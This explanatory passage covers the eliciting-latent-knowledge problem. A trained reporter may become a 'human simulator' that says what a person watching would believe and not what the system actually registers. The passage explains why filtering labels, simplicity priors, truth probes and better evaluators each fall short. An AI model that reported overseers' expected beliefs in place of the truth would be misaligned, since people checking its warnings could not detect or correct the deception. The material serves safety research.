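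They can train the reporter only on questions that people have answered. This training could produce a *direct translator*, which reports what the system's states register, or a *human simulator*, which predicts what a person watching the camera would believe. Both give the same answer and get the same reward when people are right, but the simulator gets more reward when people are wrong, as the verdict detector did in case C.

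Removing the mistaken labels doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the developers could discard the 100 questions in 1,000 that the rater in case C gets wrong. A perfect translator and a perfect simulator of the rater would each score 900 out of 900 on the rest. They would give opposite answers to all 100 discarded questions, but the training data wouldn't favour either one.

The researchers wanted a method that would work even in the worst case, so they looked for ways each proposal could fail. One proposal was to favour simpler reporters, in the hope that translating states the system already has is simpler than modelling a person. This fails if the system's concepts are so unlike ours that translating them is more complicated than modelling a person. The texture detector might be a small example, if it tracks a category that pathologists have no word for.

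As of 2026, the problem has no accepted general solution. Truth probes, a simple kind of reporter, don't always work on subjects they weren't trained on. Developers can test a reporter on questions that people once got wrong and that later outcomes have settled. If it answers 97 out of 100 of these correctly, it isn't simulating the people who made the mistakes. It could still be simulating better-informed people, who would make mistakes on other questions.

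Developers can also improve the evaluators, which leaves a simulator fewer mistakes to copy. In the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Pro, AI systems pointed out flaws that the original reviewers had missed, and people confirmed many of them. This worked because an expert can usually recognise a faulty test or a wrong answer once it is pointed out. But if every camera in the vault shows a diamond and nobody can go in to look, people have no way to check the reporter's warning.
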